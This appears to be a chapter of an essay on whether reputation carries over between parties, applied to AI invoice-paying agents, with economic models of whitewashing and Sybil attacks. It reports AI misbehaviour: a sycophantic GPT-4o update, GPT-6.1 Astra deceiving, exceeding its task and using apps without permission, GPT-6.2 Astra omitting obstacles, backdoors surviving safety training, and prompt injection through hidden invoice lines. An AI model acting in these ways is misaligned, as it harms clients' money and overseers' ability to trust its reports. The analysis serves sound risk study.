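Hakenes and Peitz note that reputations in consulting and investment banking usually pass more gradually. A junior partner works beside a senior one for years, so by the time the senior retires, clients have seen some of the junior's work and are relying partly on the junior's own record.

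### Four premises for transferring trust

These models suggest what has to be true before the good record of one party, A, gives someone grounds to trust another party, B:

1. Whatever caused A's good conduct is also present in B.
2. B's tasks resemble the ones on which A earned the record.
3. Nobody put B under A's name in order to exploit it.
4. Where any of these is uncertain, someone with enough to lose stands behind B.

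The first premise matters most, and it can hold even if B received nothing from A. A good doctor who takes over from another good doctor may have trained in a different city. Patients can still rely on the old record to some extent, because bidding for the name tends to select successors with the same ability. In Kreps's model, by contrast, owners are honest because the name is worth more than they could gain by cheating, and this incentive passes to the next owner when the name is sold.

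Cabral's model of brand stretching assumes the second premise. The third is needed because a good name attracts people who want to use it up, as shown by Tadelis and by Mailath and Samuelson. B might be able to do everything A did and still intend to collect a year's fees for careless work.

The fourth premise is an imperfect substitute for missing knowledge, because having enough to lose cannot make an unskilled B skilled. "Enough to lose" means, as before, that the expected loss from being caught at least equals the gain from cheating.

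These premises can hold to different degrees, and the customer's trust can vary accordingly. They are therefore not too strict, even though a customer can rarely be sure that any of them holds.

### A surgeon's practice

Suppose a surgeon with an excellent record retires and sells the practice. Some of the causes of that record stay, including the nurses, the equipment and the routines for preventing infection, but the surgeon's manual skill and judgement about whom not to operate on are lost. The old record is therefore better evidence about future infection rates than about whether the successor will recommend unnecessary operations.

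Suppose the retiring surgeon had serious complications in 2 per cent of operations, while a poor surgeon has them in 10 per cent. If the patient thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the successor is as good as the old surgeon, and otherwise expects a poor one, the patient's estimated risk of a serious complication is 3.6 per cent. Another thousand operations by the old surgeon would have made the 2 per cent figure more certain, but would not have changed the 80 per cent, which depends on how the successor was chosen. The successor's own results soon matter more. After 20 operations without a serious complication, the chance that the successor is good rises to 96 per cent. If three of the 20 have serious complications, it falls to 12 per cent.

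The second premise holds if the successor performs the same operations on similar patients. It fails for any procedure the old surgeon never performed, or if the successor keeps the hardest cases, which the old surgeon sent elsewhere.

The third premise is harder to check for a surgeon than for the doctors in Hakenes and Peitz's model. A patient may feel well after an operation and never learn that it was unnecessary. A successor who wanted to profit from unnecessary operations could keep patients for years, and could therefore bid a high price for the practice. So a high bid is weak evidence of good intentions.

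A retiring surgeon who sells a practice and moves abroad loses little if the successor they recommended turns out badly. There is more reason to trust the recommendation if the surgeon receives part of the price only after several years, and only if the successor's results are good. A hospital that lets the successor operate under its name may also have a lot to lose.

### MySQL and MariaDB

A software product, its name and the people who made it can all become separated. *On the Nature of Reputation*, an essay on brands and trust, recounts how the creators of MySQL, a widely used program for managing databases, sold it to Sun Microsystems, which Oracle later bought. The engineers then made a fork, a copy of the program's code that a separate team develops, and called it MariaDB. Oracle kept the name MySQL, and a different team developed the program under it.

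At the moment of the fork, the first premise held almost equally for both programs, because both had the code that had produced the good record. A user with a simple database had no reason to distrust either. How well the old record predicts the quality of later versions depends on why the code had been good. If the reason was the original engineers' judgement, the record is better evidence about MariaDB than about MySQL, despite MariaDB's unfamiliar name. If careful testing or a large paid staff mattered more, the record is better evidence about whichever project kept those.

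The second premise held for both programs as long as people used them for the same work, but it weakened as the programs gained new features. There was a particular reason to doubt the third for MySQL, because Oracle already sold its own database and might have gained if MySQL's users had moved to it. That gave Oracle a possible reason to neglect MySQL, but it doesn't prove that Oracle did. On the fourth premise, Oracle had a large business to protect, but a user would still have needed to ask how much of it depended on MySQL. MariaDB's engineers had less money at stake, though their professional reputations depended on the new program.

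The essay has no data on what users did, only an impression that most of their trust stayed with MySQL. It attributes this to people already using MySQL and never thinking about changing. If so, their loyalty is little evidence that they had good reason for it. The same is true of the 70 per cent of private patients who stay after a practice is sold, since some may trust the new doctor while others have just not got round to looking for another.

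## Whether a new AI agent is the one that earned the record

After MySQL's engineers copied their code, two programs had a claim to the same record. Thousands of AI agents could have a claim to one record. An operator can copy an agent in seconds, and within a day can rewrite its instructions or replace its model while keeping its name. So the firm with the invoice offer has to ask what this agent has in common with the one that did the earlier work.

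### What counts as the same agent

Philosophers faced this problem when they asked whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, because they first had to decide what to count. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes proposals to count models, single running copies ("instances") or personas (characters a model can play, such as the helpful assistant). Under its own proposal, two systems can share one functional self and still be separate subjects.

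A similar distinction matters for reputation. The firm can use another copy's record to predict how an agent will handle invoices, as long as the two work the same way. But if the agent sends $5,000 to a forger, the firm has to go to whoever is responsible for that particular copy to recover the money.

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) examines where an AI's identity lies. As *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes that work, one can draw the boundary around a single instance, the weights, the persona or the whole system with its memory and tools. In the experiments, moving the boundary changed a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals did. Models' descriptions of themselves also shifted with what the interviewer expected. The firm would therefore learn little by asking the agent whether it did the earlier work, and would do better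 to ask the operator which parts of the configuration have stayed the same.

### The argument that reputation cannot work for AI agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek make the most thorough case against giving AI agents reputations at all. They describe reputation as a loop in which people see what a party does, reward or punish it, record the result under its name and use the record to decide whether to deal with it again. They list eight conditions for the loop to work. Three mainly concern information. The party must keep one identity, its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour, and others must be able to observe what it does. The other five mainly concern incentives. The party must expect further dealings, both sides must remember what happened, punishment must hurt, a new identity must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from what happens to others. Hu and colleagues argue that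 people roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body that lasts, suffers and cannot be duplicated.

They then describe four features of language-model agents that undermine the conditions:

- An agent is an assembly of parts, and its operator can change any of them separately.
- Its character comes from training and instructions, so a new prompt can change it. In one study they cite, giving a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic.
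- Its memory is detachable. The weights do not change while the agent works, and anything it keeps from one job to the next sits in files that the operator can edit or delete. Outsiders can tamper with these files too, and one attack planted false memories with 98.2 per cent success just by sending the agent queries.
- Anyone who runs an agent can copy or replace it at almost no cost, which also makes it easy to abandon a bad name.

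An agent can keep the same name while everything behind it changes. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering, though it can happen without fraud, since cloud providers routinely update the models they host. They compare an agent's rating to a credit score for a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. The score is attached to the person's name, but a different personality may take out the next loan.

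A good record can mislead even if nobody changes the agent. Researchers have trained models to behave well until a certain trigger appears, and safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. This shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often one would arise by accident. An operator could also build a spotless record from thousands of tiny transactions in a few hours, then show it to a client with $10,000 to send.

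### How far the argument goes

Much of this concerns incentives, but a record can be informative without them. Winkler and his co-authors discussed a new contrast dye that had been given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. Those results were some evidence about the 168th patient because the manufacturer kept making the same dye. If an operator keeps the same configuration, the earlier invoices are evidence about later ones for the same reason.

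Hu and colleagues come close to accepting that reputation can work for agents under some conditions. They attribute the success of RepuNet, a system in which reputation helped simulated agents cooperate, to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of manipulation. They also propose cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its configuration and resetting its reputation after any change. A reset makes sense only if the reputation meant something before the change. Their argument therefore shows that reputation fails under certain common conditions, not that it can never work for agents.

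They answer seven objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that companies have reputations without having bodies. They reply that a company's reputation ultimately rests on people who can lose money, jobs or their liberty. But such people also own and run the invoice agent's operator. Another objection is that one can hold the operator accountable instead. They grant that this works for today's services, where the operator is identifiable, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail completely for agents that nobody runs any more. The firm can refuse to deal with agents like that, so this reply does not affect the $200 offer. Whether a penalty would deter a thinly funded operator is a separate question.

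Online marketplaces are a harder example for those who doubt that reputation can work for AI agents. Sellers on eBay can find a worse supplier or stop trying without telling anyone, yet buyers were still right to prefer sellers with fewer complaints. The doubters reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that goods, unlike agents, do not change, but eBay's ratings describe the sellers. An agent can change faster and more completely than a seller, but this is a difference of degree.

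The replies about technical progress are stronger. Better training makes one configuration safer, but it does not stop an operator from replacing it with another. An agent that kept learning might remember a punishment, but it would also keep changing, so its old record would describe it less accurately over time.

A firm can copy an AI agent, reset it to an earlier state or secretly replace it with another. Nobody can do this to a person, even if human identity is fluid too. But copying and resetting also make an agent easier to study. A firm can give an agent the same test a hundred times from the same starting point, whereas a bookkeeper would remember the first attempt.

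The last objection is that the comparison with dissociative identity disorder trivialises patients' suffering. They answer that they are comparing problems of governance, not experiences. Another weakness of the comparison is that the court cases they draw on are about whom to blame for something already done, while the firm wants a forecast, which it can make without settling blame.

A rating attached to a name or a payment account is no evidence about an agent whose configuration has been replaced since the rating was earned, and a client usually cannot see the change.

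### Measuring whether an agent stays the same

One could try to measure how stable an agent is. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define an agent's identity as the attributes that vary by no more than a set amount over a chosen period. They score five things: whether repeated start-ups produce recognisably the same agent, whether it remembers earlier parts of a session, whether it answers reworded questions consistently, whether its account of itself and its goals lasts from one session to the next, and whether it recovers after someone misleads it.

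Their agents scored zero on the first measure, identifiability, in all five identity experiments. The evidence is thinner than Hu and colleagues suggest when they call the study the strongest empirical evidence that agents cannot maintain a stable identity. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the score counted only close matches with an assigned name and role. Perrier and Bennett themselves say that a zero does not mean "a total lack of identity".

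The scores were also a poor guide to the quality of the agents' work, which in these tests was planning. In one experiment, agents had perfect persistence scores with two memory set-ups but planned worse with the one that looked up stored notes. In another, they planned well although the recovery score indicated failure. A firm does not need its agent to remember its job title if the agent pays the right suppliers.

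The consistency score is more relevant to invoices. The firm could adapt it by wording the same invoice in five ways, which gives ten pairs of decisions to compare. If the agent pays four versions and holds one, six of the ten pairs agree, so the score is 60 per cent. In the experiment designed to test consistency, Perrier and Bennett's agents scored zero, and their planning was mediocre.

An agent may also know all its rules and still fail to apply them together. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two persistence scores. The weak score measures whether each part of an agent's identity occurs at some point within a stretch of time, and the strong score measures whether all the parts are present at the same step. The strong score can never be higher than the weak one. Suppose the invoice agent has one rule about purchase orders and another about changed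 bank details. It might recite either rule correctly when asked, yet make a payment at a step where one of them is no longer in the text the model is working from.

### Another copy of the same configuration

Suppose the operator already runs the invoice agent for 75 similar firms and starts another copy with the same weights, instructions, tools and software. The first premise for transferring trust is that whatever caused the earlier good conduct is still present. This holds more fully for the copies than it could for any two people, since even bookkeepers who trained together differ in memory and temperament. The copies differ only in what each client has put in its copy's memory and in chance, since language models usually pick their words partly at random.

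This largely solves the problem that evidence builds up slowly. The 75 firms make 3,000 payments in a month, which would take one firm more than six years. If none of the payments goes wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent for every copy. The bound applies to the new client only if the second premise holds, that the tasks are alike. If the other 75 firms are dental practices and the new client imports machinery, its invoices may be too different for the bound to apply.

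Copies also share their flaws. Suppose a certain design of forged invoice has a 1 per cent chance of fooling any one bookkeeper. If a forger sends it to 75 firms with different bookkeepers, there is a 96 per cent chance that it fools no more than two of them. Now suppose the firms all use copies of the agent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the design exploits a flaw in it. If it does, all 75 copies pay, and otherwise none does. The average number of losses is the same in both cases. At $5,000 each, however, the agent's clients could lose $375,000 at once, when their operator would be least able to compensate them. Forgers also have more reason to look for such a flaw, because finding one would let them collect from all 75 firms. The 3,000 clean payments are little evidence against this risk if nobody has yet tried the design.

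The remaining premises are that nobody has put the agent under the old name to exploit that name's reputation, and that someone with enough to lose is responsible for the agent. Both depend on who runs the new copy. The original operator would risk losing business from its other clients, but a company that had just acquired the agent might have no other clients. A competitor might also build an imitation by questioning the original many times and training a model on the answers. Hu and colleagues use the term "fork laundering" for one form of this, in which someone modifies the clone and lets it benefit from its likeness to a trusted agent. An imitation is not an exact copy, and may differ from the original in situations where nobody has compared the two.

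### The same model with new instructions or tools

If the operator keeps the model but adds an instruction to pay early when a supplier offers a discount, the first premise still holds for the weights but not for the whole configuration. The model processes all its instructions together, so the new one could affect payments that have nothing to do with discounts. It might also make the agent quicker to pay a forger who offers 5 per cent off for payment today.

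The surrounding software can matter just as much, as tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the separate filters for biological risks rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. All of these variants had the same model name, so a buyer who knew only that "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests" could not tell whether the refusals came from the model or the software around it.

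New tools mainly affect the second premise. If the agent could pay only the accounts on an approved list, and the operator now lets it edit the list, it faces decisions that its record does not cover. The firm can keep its old estimate for payments to listed accounts but must build a new one from scratch for changes to the list. Taking a tool away is usually less worrying, because the agent loses a way of doing harm.

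The third premise may fail even though the model is the same. The operator might have added the instruction about early payment because suppliers pay it a commission, relying on clients to trust the old record without checking.

### A new model under the old name

A developer can also release a new model under an old name, with or without telling users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and a small group of trial users had liked the new version, although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. On 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions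 to reduce the problem, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, so people who had been happy with "GPT-4o" for a year had used several models. An invoice agent built on the April version would have handled about five of the firm's invoices before OpenAI withdrew it, too few to reveal anything but a large change. One likely cause of the April version's problems was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them can produce an agent that pleases its raters without doing better work.

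Later models show that a successor can be better, worse, or better in some ways and worse in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test with an earlier incident in mind, so the result is stronger evidence that OpenAI fixed a known fault than that the new model is generally restrained.

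GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September after poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its task. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it also acted in other companies' tools and services without asking permission. Yet people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. An invoice agent with that combination of traits could do more work, but it would be harder to trust with that work.

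GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle to its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so an operator who used the model without those instructions could get a less candid agent.

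A successor may also have abilities that its predecessor lacked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. If an older agent never broke into the bank's software, it may have been unable to, and its record would then be no evidence of whether a more capable agent would refrain.

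### How much an old version's record is worth

The firm still has some reason to use the old version's record, since the developer often keeps much of the training and the operator may keep everything else. It can count each old case as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version handled 1,000 invoices without a mistake and the firm gives them a weight of 10 per cent. They then count as 100 cases, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the new version's failure rate, though this bound depends heavily on the weight.

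| Weight given to 1,000 clean old cases | Equivalent new cases | Upper bound at the start | Upper bound after 100 clean cases by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 0% | 0 | none | 3% |

The firm cannot tell from the 1,000 cases which row to use. The weight is a judgement about how much the update changed, and the tests of OpenAI's models do not settle it because they did not measure how well the models pay invoices. An operator will prefer a high weight. The firm could ask whether earlier updates affected the agent's work, but few operators will have kept useful records.

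The method is also flawed because old invoices, however many there are, cannot show what the update changed. If the old version had handled 30,000 invoices without a mistake, giving them a weight of 10 per cent would put a bound of 0.1 per cent on the new version's error rate before that version had done any work.

It is often better to estimate the chance that the update did damage. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the update introduced a fault affecting one payment in 100, and that without the fault the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong. After 100 clean payments by the new version, the chance of a fault falls to about 4 per cent, and after 500 to about 0.1 per cent. The initial 10 per cent is also a judgement, but with this method a longer record for the old version does not reduce it.

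The operator can also give the old and new versions the same 500 stored invoices, a comparison that would be impossible with a surgeon and a successor. If the versions make the same decision every time, they probably disagree on no more than 0.6 per cent of invoices. The new version can err only where the old one would have erred or where the two disagree. Adding the old version's bound of 0.3 per cent therefore limits the new version's error rate to 0.9 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence that both bounds hold. If the versions disagree on a few invoices, a person can check those. The comparison will miss new kinds of forgery, and it could mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

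With this kind of replacement, the second premise usually holds, because the agent still pays the same firm's invoices. The third depends on why the model changed. A developer's routine update is probably meant to improve the model, but an operator might switch to a cheaper one and keep charging $200 until clients notice, as in Shapiro's economic model.

### A new product from a trusted developer

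The invoice agent may have a famous developer but no predecessor. The developer may have used the same staff, training methods and perhaps the same model for its other products, so the first premise holds in part. But this does little to distinguish one agent from another. Hu and colleagues note that most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). If two rival invoice agents use the same model, the model's reputation cannot help the firm choose between them.

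GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's methods can give worse results from one model to the next. OpenAI held the model back and told Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, that it fell short on safety. This is some evidence that OpenAI's review works, which matters to customers because they rely on that review to keep bad models away from their bank accounts. The GPT-4o update is evidence against this, since the reviewers had a warning and released it anyway. If a quarter of a developer's candidate models had a serious fault and its review caught four out of five of these, about 6 per cent of the models it released would still have one.

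The second premise is often the weakest for a new product. If the laboratory earned its reputation with a chatbot, users could ignore its mistakes, but a mistaken bank transfer may be impossible to reverse. The third premise is more likely to hold, because a bad product would hurt the developer's other products, as in Wernerfelt's argument about brands. But this requires customers to blame the developer. If the agent pays an invoice to the wrong account, the developer can blame the operator's instructions and the operator can blame the model. On the fourth premise, the developer has a lot to lose in total, but perhaps very little from the failure of one small operator's service.

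### An agent in place of a trusted bookkeeper

Finally, suppose the agent takes over from a bookkeeper who has retired after eleven good years. The bookkeeper's skill and honesty are gone, so the first premise mostly fails. But the firm still has some of what made the record good, such as the approved list of suppliers, the rule about purchase orders and the bank's payment limit. Part of the record still applies if those controls prevented most mistakes, but not if the bookkeeper prevented them by recognising suppliers' voices on the telephone.

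The second premise is doubtful even though the invoices are the same, because an agent can fail in ways that a person would not. A language model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and may mistake one for the other. A forger could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details. A bookkeeper who found such a line would be suspicious, but an agent might obey it. Eleven years without an incident of this kind are no evidence of how often the agent would be fooled.

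The agent usually can't exploit the bookkeeper's name unless the operator gives it that name and trains it to write emails in the same style. Suppliers might then keep trusting messages about payment without knowing that the bookkeeper had left. Hu and colleagues point out that people tend to treat fluent writing as a sign of reliability, so even without such imitation, the firm may feel that little has changed.

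As for the fourth premise, the bookkeeper had a salary and future jobs to protect, and the operator has to supply whatever replaces them for the agent. The bookkeeper's old files are more useful to the firm here than the bookkeeper's reputation, because the firm can give the agent the same invoices and compare its decisions with the bookkeeper's.

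## Why cheap identities make newcomers suspect

A bookkeeper who steals from one employer has to look for the next job under the same name, but the invoice agent's operator may be able to close its account, register a new one and offer the same agent again a week later with no complaints against it. Dropping a damaged identity and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. The plumbing firms that changed their names after a run of complaints did something similar, though renaming a plumbing firm takes more work, such as repainting the van.

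Whitewashing also hurts newcomers who have done nothing wrong, because clients cannot tell them from cheats who have come back. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) worked out how much harm this does and whether a market can avoid it.

### A market where names are free

In their model, many participants meet in random pairs in each period. Each chooses to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating gets a participant more in any single meeting, whatever the other participant does. At the end of each period, a share α of the participants leave and newcomers replace them, so the average stay is 1/α periods.

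In the model, everyone can look up the full history of every name. No real market keeps such complete records, but the assumption ensures that any loss comes from name changes and not from missing information. Participants also sometimes cheat by mistake, for example by pressing the wrong key.

If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest. Participants cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last period, and they cheat anyone who broke it. A participant who breaks the rule gains an extra 1 today but loses 2 in the next period if still in the market. With α = 0.1, the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain.

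The same rule fails when players can change names freely. A cheat takes the extra 1, picks a new name and meets people who cooperate with newcomers. The expected loss from cheating is now zero, so everyone has a reason to cheat in every period.

Punishing everybody for any act of cheating could preserve trust in newcomers if no one made mistakes. If all participants stopped cooperating for good after any cheating, nobody would want to trigger this, and everyone would cooperate. But a single mistake would end cooperation permanently. A milder version, in which the punishment lasts only a few periods, fails in a large market. If 1,000 participants each make a mistake once in 100 meetings, a period without any mistake occurs only about once in 23,000 periods, so participants would be punishing each other nearly all the time.

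### Paying dues

Treating newcomers badly for a while does work. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". When an established participant meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established participant sometimes cheats. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again, which makes the old name worth keeping.

The dues need only be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose established participants collect them in a share *q* of periods, chosen by a public random signal. A cheat who returns as a newcomer in such a period loses 2 on meeting an established participant. On meeting another newcomer, the cheat loses 1, the missed profit from collecting dues. The cheat is still in the market with probability 1 − α and meets a newcomer with probability α, so the expected loss from cheating is *q*(1 − α)(2 − α). This loss must be at least 1, the gain from cheating, so the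 smallest *q* that deters cheating is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Each time someone collects dues, the pair's combined payoff is 1 instead of 2. The chance that a given participant is established, meets a newcomer and collects is α(1 − α)*q*, which equals α/(2 − α). The average payoff per period is therefore 1 − α/(2 − α), where full cooperation would give 1 and no cooperation would give 0. These figures leave out the small direct loss from mistakes.

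| Share replaced each period (α) | Average stay | Periods in which newcomers pay dues | Newcomer's average payoff in its first period | Average payoff of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 periods | 52% | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 58% | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 4 periods | 76% | −0.14 | 0.86 |

Free names therefore reduce cooperation but don't destroy it, although people sometimes cite the paper as if they did. Friedman and Resnick write that good reputations can sustain "quite a lot" of cooperation. The loss grows with turnover, because more newcomers means more people paying dues. If more than about 38 per cent of participants left each period, even making every newcomer pay dues for one period would no longer deter cheating. That could matter for AI agents, since an operator can start a new one in seconds.

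Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other arrangement does much better. The proof covers large markets with a small but steady rate of mistakes, in which fewer than 30 per cent of participants leave each period. In any equilibrium, established participants must expect to do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, or they would cheat and come back as newcomers. This gap has to exist all the time, not only after someone has cheated, because in a large market some mistake happens in almost every period, and one more cheat hardly changes how the market treats newcomers in the next. The least wasteful way to create the gap is to move value from newcomers to established participants, as dues do. Letting newcomers start with small deals wastes more in this model, because what the newcomers give up goes to nobody.

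In this equilibrium, nobody deliberately cheats and then changes names. Nearly all newcomers are what they appear to be, but the dues still apply to them because the dues keep cheats from coming back under new names. If a firm saw that most new operators were honest and decided to trust them all, it would remove the reason for their honesty.

Dues take many forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to a known buyer at once. People who traded Magic playing cards online expected the trader without a reputation to send their card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. Shapiro's newcomer also pays dues, because it has to sell its first month of careful work at the price of careless work.

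Suspicion of newcomers can do more than financial harm. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper story about an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. For months, a girl who said she was 15 wrote to them under false pretences. After they found out, many stopped posting, and the group began checking that members had premature babies. The atmosphere put off some newcomers, who presumably needed the support as much as anyone.

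### What a new name is worth to the invoice agent's operator

In the model, the gain from cheating is only as large as the profit from one honest meeting. The invoice agent's operator could gain much more by stealing $10,000, which is 50 months' fees.

The earlier estimate that an established provider would lose $19,800 applies only if it cannot replace the client. If the operator can return under a new name and find a similar client within three months, it loses only $600 in fees. With an 80 per cent chance of being caught, the expected loss is $480. Unless a court or a bank can trace the operator behind the new name, the firm can expect very little protection from the operator's concern for its reputation.

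Making newcomers work unpaid for longer would not solve the problem. To make the theft unprofitable, a new name would have to go without fees for more than five years, and few honest newcomers would wait that long. A dishonest operator may not have to wait at all if it runs several names side by side and steals under only some of them. One company can easily run five invoice agents under five names, while a person could hardly hold five bookkeeping jobs that way.

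### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

A market can also openly charge a fee for each new name. This makes whitewashing expensive without anyone having to cheat newcomers, and the money need not be wasted, since someone else receives it. The market could even share the fees among its members, so that participants who stayed for an average time got their money back. But some people would then stay just to collect, and those who expected to leave early would lose out.

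If the market keeps the fees, they shut out honest people who are short of money. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with α = 0.1 and two groups, one of which feels the loss of a dollar 100 times as keenly as the other. A fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating and re-entering is worth about 111 honest meetings to a poor participant, who can expect only ten before leaving, so the poor stay away. In the invoice market, the fee would have to be at least $10,000 for each name, and a small operator with one client would need more than four years to earn it back. A bond is less of a burden because an honest operator would eventually recover it, but somebody has to decide when the operator forfeits it.

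Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit themselves to one name. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym for a particular market and never issues a second. People may still use replaceable names, but others will assume the worst of them, so honest participants choose the permanent one. Newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first, because a cheat cannot return as a newcomer. Cooperation is then almost complete, and nobody is excluded for lack of money.

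The intermediary need not know who uses which pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks that she has never applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet.
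3. She takes out the sheet, which now proves that the pseudonym is genuine but doesn't show whose it is.

An applicant should wait a random time before using her new pseudonym, or the intermediary could guess that the latest pseudonym to appear belongs to the latest applicant. A cheat could still borrow other people's real identities to get more pseudonyms. If one pseudonym covers every kind of business, a cheat's bad record follows him everywhere, but honest people also can't separate activities they might prefer to keep apart.

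Because anyone can copy an AI agent, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator. The firm would then know that an operator with a clean record had not come back under a new name, but not whether the operator had changed the agent's configuration since earning that record. Where setting up another company is cheap, allowing one pseudonym per company would achieve much less than allowing one per person.

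### Many names at once

A cheat can also use many identities at once. In a Sybil attack, one party creates false identities and has them act as if they were independent, for example by praising one another. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described the problem for computer networks that guard against faulty members by relying on several at once, which gives no protection if one party controls them all. Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities, or unless conditions hold that no large network could meet, such as all participants having about the same computing power and proving it at the same time. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity.

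On some sites, agents already outnumber the people behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is roughly 88 agents for each person. Someone may have good reasons to run 88 agents, but a reader would be mistaken to treat the agents' opinions as those of 88 different people.

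The most detailed measurements concern ERC-8004, the standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 until 13 May. Each reviewer is a wallet, or blockchain account, and anyone can open as many wallets as they like. The standard stops an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can send a little money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there.

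| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Wallets that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of these wallets flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
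| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged wallets that had received their first money from a common source. Some of these wallets may belong to strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange, rather than to a single owner, so the true shares may be lower. Some cases leave little doubt, however. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards.

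Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Many of the flagged ratings look more like automatic bulk rating than owners praising their own agents.

Other findings do not depend on how one detects Sybils. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. For the median agent, one extra rating of 100 would push its average above 90. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but because the standard sets no sensible limits on scores, a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

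So far the sums involved are small. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total. The researchers did not examine whether anyone lost money by believing a false score. But a fake rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, and would cost no more if the agent were seeking access to a bank account holding $10,000. A firm should give such ratings no weight unless it knows who left them.

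### Whether a better formula would help

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation score is proof against Sybil attacks, in which a cheat adds false identities, apart from useless scores such as one that gives everybody the same mark. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between participants, so it would stay the same if they swapped labels. The result applies to scores calculated from a fixed picture of who trusts whom. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version, which holds even if the cheat can add only one false identity.

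Symmetry is the weak point of a reputation formula that uses only the pattern of links between participants. Suppose a badly rated operator creates a complete copy of the network, with a fake counterpart for every participant. The formula must give the best-rated participant's counterpart the same score as the original, so the operator can do business as that counterpart.

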